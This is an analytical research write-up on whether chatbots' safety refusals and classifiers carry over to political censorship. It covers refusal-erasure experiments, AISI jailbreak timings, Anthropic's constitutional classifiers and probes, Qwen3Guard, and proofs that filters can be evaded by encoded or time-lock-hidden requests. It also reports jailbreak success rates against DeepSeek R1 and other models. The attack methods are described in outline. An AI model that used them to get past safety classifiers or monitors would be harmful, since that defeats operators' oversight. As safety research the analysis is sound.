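If political and general refusals used entirely separate mechanisms, the researchers should have been able to reach 100% refusal on politics without affecting other subjects. If they shared one mechanism, general refusals might have risen together with political ones from the start. The result lies between the two, which suggests partial separation. But a shared mechanism could produce the same pattern if political prompts were already closer to being refused, since a moderate push would affect them first. Large changes to a model's activations can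 also damage its behaviour in general. And the experiment compared political prompts with general ones, so it does not show how refusals to help with weapons would change.

### Erasing politics from a model

Yadav and colleagues changed how a model represents the subject of a request instead of its tendency to refuse. They used LEACE, a method that edits a model's activations so that a simple classifier can no longer tell whether a prompt has a chosen property, in this case whether it is political. To find this property, they compared 150 political prompts with 150 prompts about non-political taboos.

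The researchers then measured refusals on 3,600 political prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld, and half from prompts on subjects sensitive in China, which they had rewritten for six countries. The erasure experiment covered two of their seven models.

| Model | Refused before erasure | Refused after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 63.1% | 14.9% |
| OLMo 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 21.0% | 9.4% |

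The edit removed the information it targeted. A classifier that had identified political prompts perfectly fell to 35% accuracy on Llama and 46% on OLMo, where guessing would give 50%. If Llama had refused these requests only because they looked dangerous, removing the political information should have left most of the refusals in place. The large drop in refusals suggests that they depended on Llama recognising politics, so training it to recognise disguised weapons requests might do little to strengthen them.

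Yadav and colleagues report the refusal rate after the erasure, but that rate excludes nonsense answers, and they don't report how many there were. The same edit stopped LlamaGuard 3, a classifier built on a language model, from producing any usable output, so it may have damaged Llama as well. They also don't report whether Llama still refused the non-political taboo prompts. If it stopped refusing those too, the edit weakened refusal in general, and we could learn little about politics from the result.

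In another test, the researchers left the models unchanged and removed the harmful part of each request. They extracted the prompt's topic and asked only whether the model could answer questions about it. Qwen 2.5 32B's refusal rate fell from 38.7% to 4.8%. The rate for the version of R1 they tested, a Llama model trained on R1's outputs, fell only from 25.8% to 11.8%. This model apparently reacts to the sensitive topic itself, which is hard to explain by a general sensitivity to dangerous instructions.

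Yadav and colleagues also tested a well-known jailbreak that combines a claim that the model has no restrictions with emotional pressure to comply. The jailbreak made several models less likely to comply.

| Model | Refused plain request | Refused under manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 62.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 29.7% |
| R1 (70B version) | 25.8% | 27.4% |
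| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 21.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 29.7% |

The published breakdown for GPT-4o adds up to only about 92%, and two of its entries are identical to Qwen's, so one of the rows probably contains a copying error. About 88% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses were irrelevant or nonsensical, so its apparent drop in refusals is almost meaningless.

Yadav and colleagues attribute the results to competing objectives, since the model has to choose between following the user and following its safety rules. Training against jailbreaks could also explain the rise in refusals. If developers taught GPT-4o and Qwen to treat this sort of manipulation as a warning sign, the models would become more cautious about any request that used it, including a political one. Work on dangerous requests would then also make political refusals harder to bypass, as the claim about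 censorship requires.

Mixtral does not fit this explanation well, because its refusals also rose even though Yadav and colleagues suspect that its developers did little explicit safety training. The researchers also did not compare versions of a model before and after such training, so their experiment cannot identify the cause.

Even if the explanation is right, the protection is narrow, because a model that resists conspicuous manipulation can still fail to detect a forbidden request that a user has simply reworded. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models answered most of the political questions they had first refused in English once the questions were reworded without changing their meaning.

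### Robustness follows investment

The same model can be much harder to jailbreak on some subjects than on others. Xander Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tries to break the safeguards of leading models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) measures robustness by how long the team needs to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that reliably obtains harmful information over many requests. For one model, the team needed about 5 hours for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

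That is a thirtyfold difference. If all refusals had become harder to bypass at the same rate, the work on biology would have made the other categories about as hard to break. Davies attributes the difference to companies' dedicated investment in a small set of dangerous requests.

Part of that investment may have gone into a classifier that detects only biology content, which would not affect other subjects even if the model's own refusals on different subjects were closely connected. Davies mentions both classifiers and extra training as ways to improve robustness but does not say how much each contributed. His figures therefore suggest that a company's biology safeguards as a whole do little for other subjects, but they do not isolate the effect of training. He also calls attack time a rough metric and does not discuss political requests.

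Models do not become robust just by becoming more capable, either. In a jailbreaking competition that the institute ran with the company Gray Swan AI, robustness rose only slightly with scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The summary of the talk gives an R² of 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. By contrast, the time needed to break a model rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart, which Davies credits to effort by companies. His team still broke every model it tested. A censor should therefore expect to have to work on making political restrictions robust, even as the underlying models improve.

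Tests of Chinese models also suggest that robustness depends on the company. For *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 test questions based on the 31 risks in the 2024 Chinese requirements, then added disguised versions. The table shows the share of answers to the plain questions that judges found unsafe.

| Risk group | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
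|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 4.5% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59.5% |
| Discrimination | 14.1% | 21.1% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
| Commercial violations | 12.4% | 11.2% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Violating other people's rights | 6.1% | 9.4% | 19.7% | 66.1% |

DeepSeek's two models did best on core socialist values when the questions were in Chinese, as one would expect of a company that worries about the regulator. But R1's share of unsafe answers in that category rose from 14.8% to 59.5% when the questions were in English. If R1's safe behavior carries over so poorly between two languages on the same subjects, there is little reason to assume it would carry over from weapons to politics. The comparison is imperfect because the category includes terrorism and pornography as well as subversion and separatism.

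With disguised questions, V3 gave unsafe answers 95% to 100% of the time in many categories, while R1 typically did so 80% to 95% of the time, even though V3 was the stricter of the two when asked plainly. Tencent's Hunyuan, which has to follow the same rules, averaged only 1.9% and did well in most categories, political and otherwise. A mechanism shared across categories would produce this pattern, but so would training the model on the whole list of risks or putting a filter around the service.

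DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the same weakness as DeepSeek's early models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) got past its safeguards on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism in 98% to 100% of attempts. Even if refusals were closely connected inside that model, its weapons refusals are so easy to bypass that they would add almost no robustness to the political ones. DeepSeek would have to harden the political refusals separately.

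## Classifiers that enforce a written policy

DeepSeek could also leave its model unchanged and use separate classifiers to check requests and answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took this approach at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*, after finding that training a model on successful attacks did not generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

### From written rules to a filter

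Anthropic calls the content policy for a classifier a "constitution", which lists kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. The chemical-weapons version blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production. It allows explanations of household chemicals, common medicines and high-school chemistry. A classifier trained without the list of allowed content would block many more harmless questions.

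A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to help without restrictions, then writes requests and answers for every item on both lists. Each example gets its label from the item it was written for, so nobody has to sort the examples by hand. The developers create more examples by translating and rewording the originals and applying known jailbreaks to them. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they mix in ordinary harmless text.

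They use these examples to fine-tune two language models. One checks the user's input. The other checks the answer while the chatbot is still writing it, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). For an answer of T tokens, the output classifier's training mainly reduces

Σ from t = 1 to T of −[ y log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − p_t) ]

where y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and p_t is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the whole answer is harmful. The sum rewards the classifier for recognising a harmful answer early. When p_t passes a threshold, the service stops the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

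As with refusal training, a different policy changes only the labels (here y), not the formula.

### How well Anthropic's classifiers resist attack

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and no submission obtained even half the detail of an unrestricted model on all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a usable product.

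An improved version, trained on the chemical-weapons policy, cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But nobody spent thousands of hours attacking this version, so the evidence that the classifiers withstand determined attackers comes from a different system than the evidence that they rarely block ordinary users.

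Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against the helpful-only model and 14% against a model with ordinary safety training. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers, which probably explains why so few attacks succeeded even against the helpful-only model. Still, nearly all the protection came from the classifiers, so a company whose model is easy to jailbreak could gain a lot from them.

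Attackers later got around this design by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, or by having the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier could not recognise it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt. It detects disguised answers more easily but costs 50% more to run.

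To bring the cost down, they ran a cheap check on everything and sent only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. In the final version, the cheap check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the chatbot produces anyway:

p = σ( w · a + b )

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and p is the estimated probability of harm. Calculating p takes very little computation compared with running another language model. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, so the training gives most weight to the tokens where the probe's estimate of harm is highest. It also averages scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not cause the exchange to be flagged. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

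In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
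| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large, but the gain in robustness from adding the probe is uncertain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the rate for the version without the probe, the expected number was 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck.

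Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the version without the probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty results may therefore overstate how well these systems withstand the best attackers.

### Classifiers that accept other policies

Anthropic has to retrain its classifiers when the policy changes. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that do not need retraining for a new policy. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), they label content by reasoning from a policy that the operator provides. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this "bring-your-own-policy". An operator could edit the text of a weapons policy to make it a ban on criticising the government.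 The smaller model fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed.

Applying the new policy accurately is harder. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model reached 46.3% accuracy on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, and GPT-5 reached 43.2%. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks. The reasoning models can also be too slow and expensive to check every message. A censor with plenty of examples would therefore probably train a classifier, and use a model like gpt-oss-safeguard for newly sensitive subjects where nobody has collected examples yet.

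Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) has released Qwen3Guard, a classifier that sorts prompts and answers into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its nine categories of harm include violence, self-harm and "Politically Sensitive Topics". The political category covers only deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where this could deceive the public or harm society. This wording would allow an accurate account of the Tiananmen killings.

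How Qwen3Guard treats such an account depends on both the definition and its training examples. The Qwen team tested it on PolST, an in-house Chinese dataset of 1,412 prompts and 4,038 answers on politically sensitive topics. The labels reflect the team's view of what is harmful, so a high score shows that the classifier's decisions match that view, not that the flagged statements are false.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine two measures:

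F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged items that are labelled harmful, and R is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The last row of the table is calculated from the size of the collection, for comparison.

| Classifier | F1, political prompts | F1, political answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 48.3 | 46.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 19.8 | 28.0 |
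| NemoGuard 8B (Nvidia) | 5.7 | 26.3 |
| Flagging everything | 75.8 | 66.7 |

The other classifiers let most of the political material through, so they scored lower than a classifier that flagged everything would. Poor ability in Chinese does not explain this, because PolyGuard-Qwen scored 87.2 and Llama Guard 3 scored 70.3 on a Chinese translation of a general safety test. Training a classifier on general harms therefore does not also teach it to enforce Qwen's political labels. The training method transfers to politics much better than a finished classifier does. Qwen3Guard's developers used ordinary fine-tuning, and it enforces the political labels about as well as its other rules.

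A classifier can also help train the chatbot. Qwen used Qwen3Guard to score the answers of a small model, Qwen3-4B, during reinforcement learning. When the reward depended only on safety, the model learned to refuse almost everything. A better reward gave the lowest scores to unsafe answers, somewhat higher scores to refusals, and usually the highest to safe and helpful answers. With the model's reasoning mode off, a different classifier judged 98.1% of its responses safe on a test that included disguised harmful requests, up from 64.7%, and refusals fell from 12.9% to 5.3%.

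The experiment dealt with general harms. With a classifier for banned political content, the same reward would usually favour deflection over refusal.

### What a political version would have to change

A developer who wanted to turn Anthropic's system into a political filter could keep the training formulas, the probe and the division into a check that uses little compute and one that uses more. The developer would have to change the lists of blocked and allowed content and some of the disguises used in training.

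The developer would also need a model that will write the forbidden material. Models with safety training rarely produce unsafe answers, so the Qwen team used a base model without that training to write examples of ordinary harms. A censor may find it harder to get a suitable model, because a model trained on no text about an event cannot write realistic examples of what people say about it.

A censor would need a different scale to judge whether an attack succeeded. Sharma and colleagues compared each answer with a list of technical details that an unrestricted model would give. In the bounty programme, they counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unrestricted model's. That threshold would be too high for many political subjects, because half a biography may contain everything the censor wanted to hide.

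Timing also matters more for censorship. During the bounty programme, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. That many tokens are little help to someone following a long chemical procedure, but they are enough to say what happened in Tiananmen Square. In about 86% of cases, the version of Qwen3Guard that checks answers as they appear first flagged a problem in the same sentence as human annotators did. If that sentence names a dissident, the user may have read the name before the answer stops. The operator could hold back each sentence until the classifier has checked it, but this would slow the chatbot down.

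The running cost would probably rise too. Almost all of a probe system's cost comes from the exchanges it passes to the expensive classifier. If political questions are much more common than questions about weapons, more traffic will need this second check. Twice as many referrals would roughly double the cost, but it would still be only about 7% of the cost of Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers.

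The published measurements cover only parts of such a system. Anthropic's figures show how well classifiers withstand attackers who want information about weapons. The PolST figures show how well a classifier sorts a fixed collection of political texts, without anyone revising blocked prompts to get past it. Neither set of figures includes an attack success rate for a political filter. Noels and colleagues saw signs of separate filters in Russian chatbots but did not try to bypass them.

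### False alarms when forbidden messages are rare or common

An operator also has to care about how many innocent users a classifier blocks. This depends on how common forbidden messages are. Suppose a share q of all messages breaks the policy. The classifier detects a share d of those and wrongly blocks a share f of the rest. The share of blocks that are correct is then

dq / ( dq + f(1 − q) )

The numbers in this example are invented. A service receives 10 million messages a day, and its classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Either 100 messages a day ask for help with weapons, or 50,000 ask for politically banned content.

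| | Weapons policy | Political policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden messages | 100 | 50,000 |
| Forbidden messages blocked | 95 | 47,500 |
| Harmless messages blocked | about 50,000 | 49,750 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 0.2% | 49% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns. For about the same number of false alarms, the censor gets 500 times as many correct blocks. A developer may accept the weapons figures because a single success could kill many people. But the developer can conclude almost nothing about a user from one block, while a censor who suspected every blocked user would be right about half the time.

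This advantage depends on the two policies having the same false-alarm rate, and a political policy may well have a higher one. A rule against purifying restricted chemicals leaves out most of chemistry, but a rule against harming the national image is much vaguer, and permitted questions about China's political system use many of the same words as forbidden ones. Annotators will disagree about borderline questions, and a classifier trained on their labels will judge those questions inconsistently.

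Qwen's results are some evidence of this. The team trained stricter and looser versions of its classifier and marked the examples on which they disagreed as controversial. On the political prompts, the final 8B model scored 88.6 when it treated controversial cases as unsafe and 72.3 when it treated them as safe. Many of the prompts the team considers harmful must therefore lie near the boundary. The same change lowered the score on Aegis, a general safety test in English, from 91.4 to 76.0, so the effect is not limited to politics.

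The same F1 score is compatible with different false-alarm rates. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 88.6 would mean the classifier wrongly flagged about 98 of the 550 harmless prompts in PolST, or 18%. With other values of precision and recall, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 40%. The harmless prompts are also presumably closer to forbidden subjects than most everyday messages are.

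Suppose that 500,000 of the harmless messages in the example concern politics or history. If the classifier wrongly blocks 18% of those and 0.1% of the other harmless messages, it raises about 99,450 false alarms, which is 1% of all harmless messages. The share of blocks that are correct falls from 49% to 32%. The classifier blocks nearly one in five permitted messages about politics or history, whereas China's standard lets a chatbot refuse at most 5% of the questions it should answer.

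The table shows the effect of other false-alarm rates on the political policy, with the detection rate still at 95%.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless messages blocked per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4,975 | 91% |
| 0.5% | 49,750 | 49% |
| 2% | 199,000 | 19% |
| 5% | 497,500 | 9% |

When the political filter blocks 5% of harmless messages, most of its advantage is gone. The share of its blocks that are correct is still higher than for the weapons filter, but it blocks ten times as many harmless messages as the weapons filter did at 0.5%. The top row uses the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their weapons classifier, and a political classifier that matched this rate would censor very efficiently.

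Some political bans are also easy to define. A classifier can enforce a ban on any mention of a particular person more easily than a rule that allows praise and forbids criticism. A state can therefore reduce borderline cases by broadening its ban, but chatbots then can't give the answers the state wants, including the official version of events.

### What no filter can guarantee

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use "censorship" for any restriction a provider places on a model's inputs or outputs. They distinguish rules about form, such as a list of banned words, from rules about meaning, and argue that no filter can completely enforce rules about meaning.

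One of their arguments relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general procedure can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter therefore can't recognise every harmful program. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real machines, although detecting malicious software is hard in practice too. Because the theorem is about programs, it has little direct bearing on whether a filter can recognise ordinary text, such as a biography of a dissident.

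Their other proof applies to any text of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the filter checks only the output and does not know the code, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. For any sentence the filter allows, such as "The soup is ready," some code turns a forbidden sentence into exactly that one, and the user may know that code. To be certain of stopping the forbidden message, the filter would have to block the sentence about soup and, by the same reasoning, every other sentence. A consistent filter of this kind must therefore allow everything or block everything.

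Real models make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, and many users would not know how to set one up. Disguising the model's answers can also make them worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks using disguised answers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. The proof in its strict form does not apply to an exchange classifier, which also checks the prompt in which the user describes the code.

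The classifier would still be vulnerable to what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic attack, in which a user obtains harmless pieces in separate conversations and combines them. The user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. A programmer may know this about malicious software, and an activist could easily assemble a protest flyer this way. But someone who has never heard of the Tiananmen killings would not know what to ask for.

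Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where people manage risks they cannot eliminate. An operator can check for fixed patterns, limit answers to an approved list, restrict access to trusted users and monitor what users do. A censor can use the same measures, and China's rules already require some of them.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, derive a different limit from the computing power of filters. A filter normally has to be cheaper to run than the model it guards, since otherwise the operator could use the filter's model as the chatbot. Their main proof exploits this difference with a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. One such puzzle asks for

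r^(2^t) mod n

which is the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who does not know the primes is believed to need t squarings, one after another, and extra computers do not help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits, and the attacker uses these digits to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle and cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

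The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the digits, and that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. It also requires a model that looks for such puzzles and solves them. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model can exist but accept that its behavior may be contrived. Their proof gives no reason to think that a user could do this with DeepSeek or Claude today.

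Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters on answers. For any model, there can be another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof requires harm that is very hard to detect from the text. When harm is easy to recognise, they point out, an output filter is trivial to build. A plain account of the Tiananmen killings is easy to recognise, so the proof does not rule out a filter that blocks it. Nor does the proof apply just because a rule is vague, since more computing power would not resolve a disagreement about what harms the national image.

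Neither paper's proofs cover a filter that uses the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does. Such a filter isn't guaranteed to work, but any company that runs its own model can build one to block content about weapons or politics.

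## How well political restrictions hold when users rephrase

DeepSeek's R1 censors almost every plain question on the subjects that Chinese censors care about most, but its restrictions failed almost completely against a jailbreak. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors and that three American models do not treat as harmful. With the jailbreak, they got R1 to answer 97.86% of them.

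### The prompts that R1 censors

To find sensitive subjects, Naseh and colleagues went through 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were archived by China Digital Times, an independent news organisation. They listed 96 subjects, including people, historical events and broader themes such as Taiwan. About 90% of the prompts came from Reddit and Twitter posts, and GPT-4o wrote the others. The researchers dropped any prompt that at least one of the three American models flagged as unsafe. Of the rest, they kept only those that R1 censored.

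Without that filter, the result would be hard to interpret. In the earlier collection, o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the prompts, so only about 200 could show R1 withholding something for political reasons alone. A successful attack on that collection would mostly show that R1's safety refusals are weak.

R1 gave a stock answer in line with the official position to 97.3% of the 10,030 prompts and openly refused the other 2.7%. In both cases it skipped the reasoning it normally writes out first. A scorer that looked only for refusals would therefore count about 9,760 of the prompts as answered even without a jailbreak.

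The collection contains only prompts that R1 censors, so it can't show how often R1 censors questions about China. To measure that, the researchers had another model write 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was two-thirds, for questions about the Great Leap Forward.

DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13.4% of the same 10,030 prompts. The comparison is biased against R1 because the researchers chose the prompts based on how R1 reacted to them. But R1 also censored nearly all the new questions, so the choice of prompts probably explains little of the gap. On the questions that Ying and colleagues wrote about China's 31 risks, V3 was stricter than R1. DeepSeek evidently made V3 more cautious in general and R1 more cautious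 about Chinese politics.

### What the jailbreak obtained

The 97.86% attack success rate covers only prompts that R1 had censored when the researchers asked them plainly. The attack failed on 215 prompts. R1 refused 13 of them outright, and on the other 202 it wrote out its reasoning but ended with a refusal or a stock answer.

The researchers attacked a copy of R1 running outside DeepSeek's service. The success rate could be much lower in DeepSeek's app in China, where users have less control over the model and may also face filters that the copy lacks. The attack also exploits a peculiarity of R1 that a developer could try to train away. The result therefore shows that the restrictions in R1's weights were weak against one tailored attack in 2025.

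An answer counted as a success if R1 reasoned about the question and then neither refused nor repeated the official line, whether or not the answer was true. As a partial check on accuracy, Naseh and colleagues compared the recovered answers with those of R1-1776, a version that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. GPT-4.1 judged the recovered answer more accurate in 58% of comparisons, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. In one case, GPT-4.1 flagged as incorrect R1-1776's claim that the dissident Qin Yongmin was a student leader in the 1989 protests. Because the judges only compared pairs of answers, we can't infer how many of the recovered answers were accurate.

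### Asking in another language

Some of R1's restrictions weaken without any jailbreak. Naseh and colleagues translated all 10,030 prompts into three languages and asked again.

| Language of the prompt | Censored by R1 |
|---|---|
| English | 100% (by selection) |
| Chinese | 99.6% |
| Korean | 81.3% |
| Farsi | 61.2% |

R1's answers vary from run to run, so a few prompts might get past the restrictions on a second attempt in any language. This can't explain much of the drop in Korean and Farsi, because the rate in Chinese hardly fell. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have put less effort into Korean and Farsi when training the model.

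The language of the question strongly affected how often Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with the Chinese Communist Party. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the model political questions and measured the share of the party's talking points that its answers agreed with. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), the share was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and the model was only minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. An earlier CAISI test of DeepSeek's V3.1 found misleading talking points in 12% of Chinese answers and 5% of English ones, as reported in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The figures for the two models are not directly comparable because CAISI expanded its set of questions between the evaluations.

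These gaps matter less to the people the restrictions are meant for. For a user in China who knows only Chinese, R1's restrictions hold 99.6% of the time. The easier ways around them are available mainly to people who know another language, many of whom can already read foreign news.

In 2025, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, also ran a small test in Korean. The network-equipment company Cisco had reported that R1 was easy to jailbreak on subjects such as cybercrime and weapons. To check this, a researcher who was not a computer scientist put about ten questions on Chinese politics to R1. Its early answers were that China could not become a democracy and that the Chinese people support Xi Jinping. Later answers in the same conversation described forced labour and mass surveillance in Xinjiang and included the statement that many people view Xi's leadership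 as dictatorial.

The test gives no success rate, and even the first direct questions drew partial answers. The researcher did not ask the later questions in a fresh conversation, so the earlier exchanges may not have affected the later answers. The last question also asked R1 to explain Xi's "dictatorial behavior", which already assumes that his behavior is dictatorial. R1 left about one in five of Naseh's prompts uncensored in Korean, so one would expect a few frank answers without any jailbreak.

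The researcher concluded that the test supported Cisco's finding. That conclusion assumes that a model with weak restrictions on weapons will also have weak restrictions on politics, which still needs evidence.

### Requests from citizens

Liu and colleagues measured political refusals in a more controlled way than either of these studies, changing only where a citizen's request was set. Their 216 requests cover 18 policies, such as pension reform and rules for online speech, and a third of the requests are set in fictional places. The four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in foreign democracies, and 28.5% of those set in fictional places.

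For example, Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined to help and pointed the user towards official channels.

The companies differ widely, which the averages don't show. The last column of the table shows how much more often a model refused when users wanted to organise other people than when they wanted to write something alone.

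| Model | Refused, China | Refused, foreign democracy | Extra refusals for organising, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% | 49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8% | 12.5% | 42 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 84.7% | 11.1% | 19 |

Doubao accounts for most of the refusals about foreign countries. DeepSeek reacts strongly to mentions of China and hardly at all to whether the user wants to organise people.

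Research on Chinese social media has found that censors remove calls for collective action more consistently than they remove criticism. Three of the four chatbots follow this pattern, and so do the averages across all four.

| Position of the user | Refused, writing alone | Refused, organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government's policy | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government's policy | 41.7% | 65.7% |

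The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help one person criticise it. They refused to help with a community event, such as a charity book drive, only 8 percentage points more often than with a comparable solo task, so a general tendency to refuse organising requests does not fully explain the difference.

The models also refused more than this pattern would require. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese whether each request involved mobilising people, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly classified 95.2% of the solo criticism as not mobilising anyone. Yet they had refused about a fifth of the requests they labelled as not mobilising anyone. These three models can tell a letter to a newspaper from a protest, but their refusals do not always follow that distinction. Doubao refused to classify most of the requests to organise people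 in China.

The models' open refusals depended much less on the country when the citizen requests were in Chinese. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies fell from about 62 percentage points in English to 18 in Chinese. The gap in Chinese is 32 points if partly helpful answers also count as withholding. A tester who counted refusals in English would therefore get a misleading picture of how the same restrictions work in Chinese.

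Kimi's results show how much the choice of measure matters. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking fairly open in English because it rarely repeated the party's talking points. The newer Kimi K2.6 refused 85% of citizen requests about China in English. The change of version may explain some of the gap, but a model can also describe a protest accurately and still refuse to help someone hold one.

Liu and colleagues did not report attacks on these citizen requests. Their result for rephrasing comes from a different collection.

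### What the attacked requests ask for

The automated search that recovered 74.5% of first refusals used 144 requests about authoritarian politics. The appendix describes 96 of them, in eight groups of 12:

- manipulating elections
- censoring the press
- staging a military coup
- persecuting an ethnic group
- building a surveillance state
- suppressing the opposition
- creating a personality cult
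- eroding democracy

These appear to be the requests that Liu and colleagues adapted from Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval*, where Andrew Hall tests whether AI models will resist authoritarian requests. They are requests for help with repression. The 74.5% therefore measures how often Chinese models that first refused to help a would-be censor later helped. It does not measure how often a citizen can get information that a censor has withheld, or get help with a petition.

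Liu and colleagues do not describe the other 48 requests. Some or all might come from citizens, but they make up only a third of the collection. The paper reports results by model and language, but not by subject.

Most of the refusals in this test are probably closer to safety refusals than to political ones. On a subset of 58 repression requests, American models refused 64.7% when the researchers asked plainly, and Chinese models refused 88.8%. Most developers outside China would also want a model to refuse to plan the persecution of an ethnic group.

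The search still gives evidence of how robust refusals on political subjects can be. Liu and colleagues gave every model the same number of attempts and counted a success only when a judge model gave the answer the top score. The table shows the share of initial refusals that the search overcame.

| Model | Chinese | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.9% | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38.0% | 15.6% | 34.6% |
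| GPT-5.5 | 60.4% | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 38.5% | 67.6% | 50.7% |
| Doubao | 83.3% | 69.4% | 86.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.4% | 73.6% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 91.1% | 81.4% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek | 57.6% | 87.5% | 26.6% |

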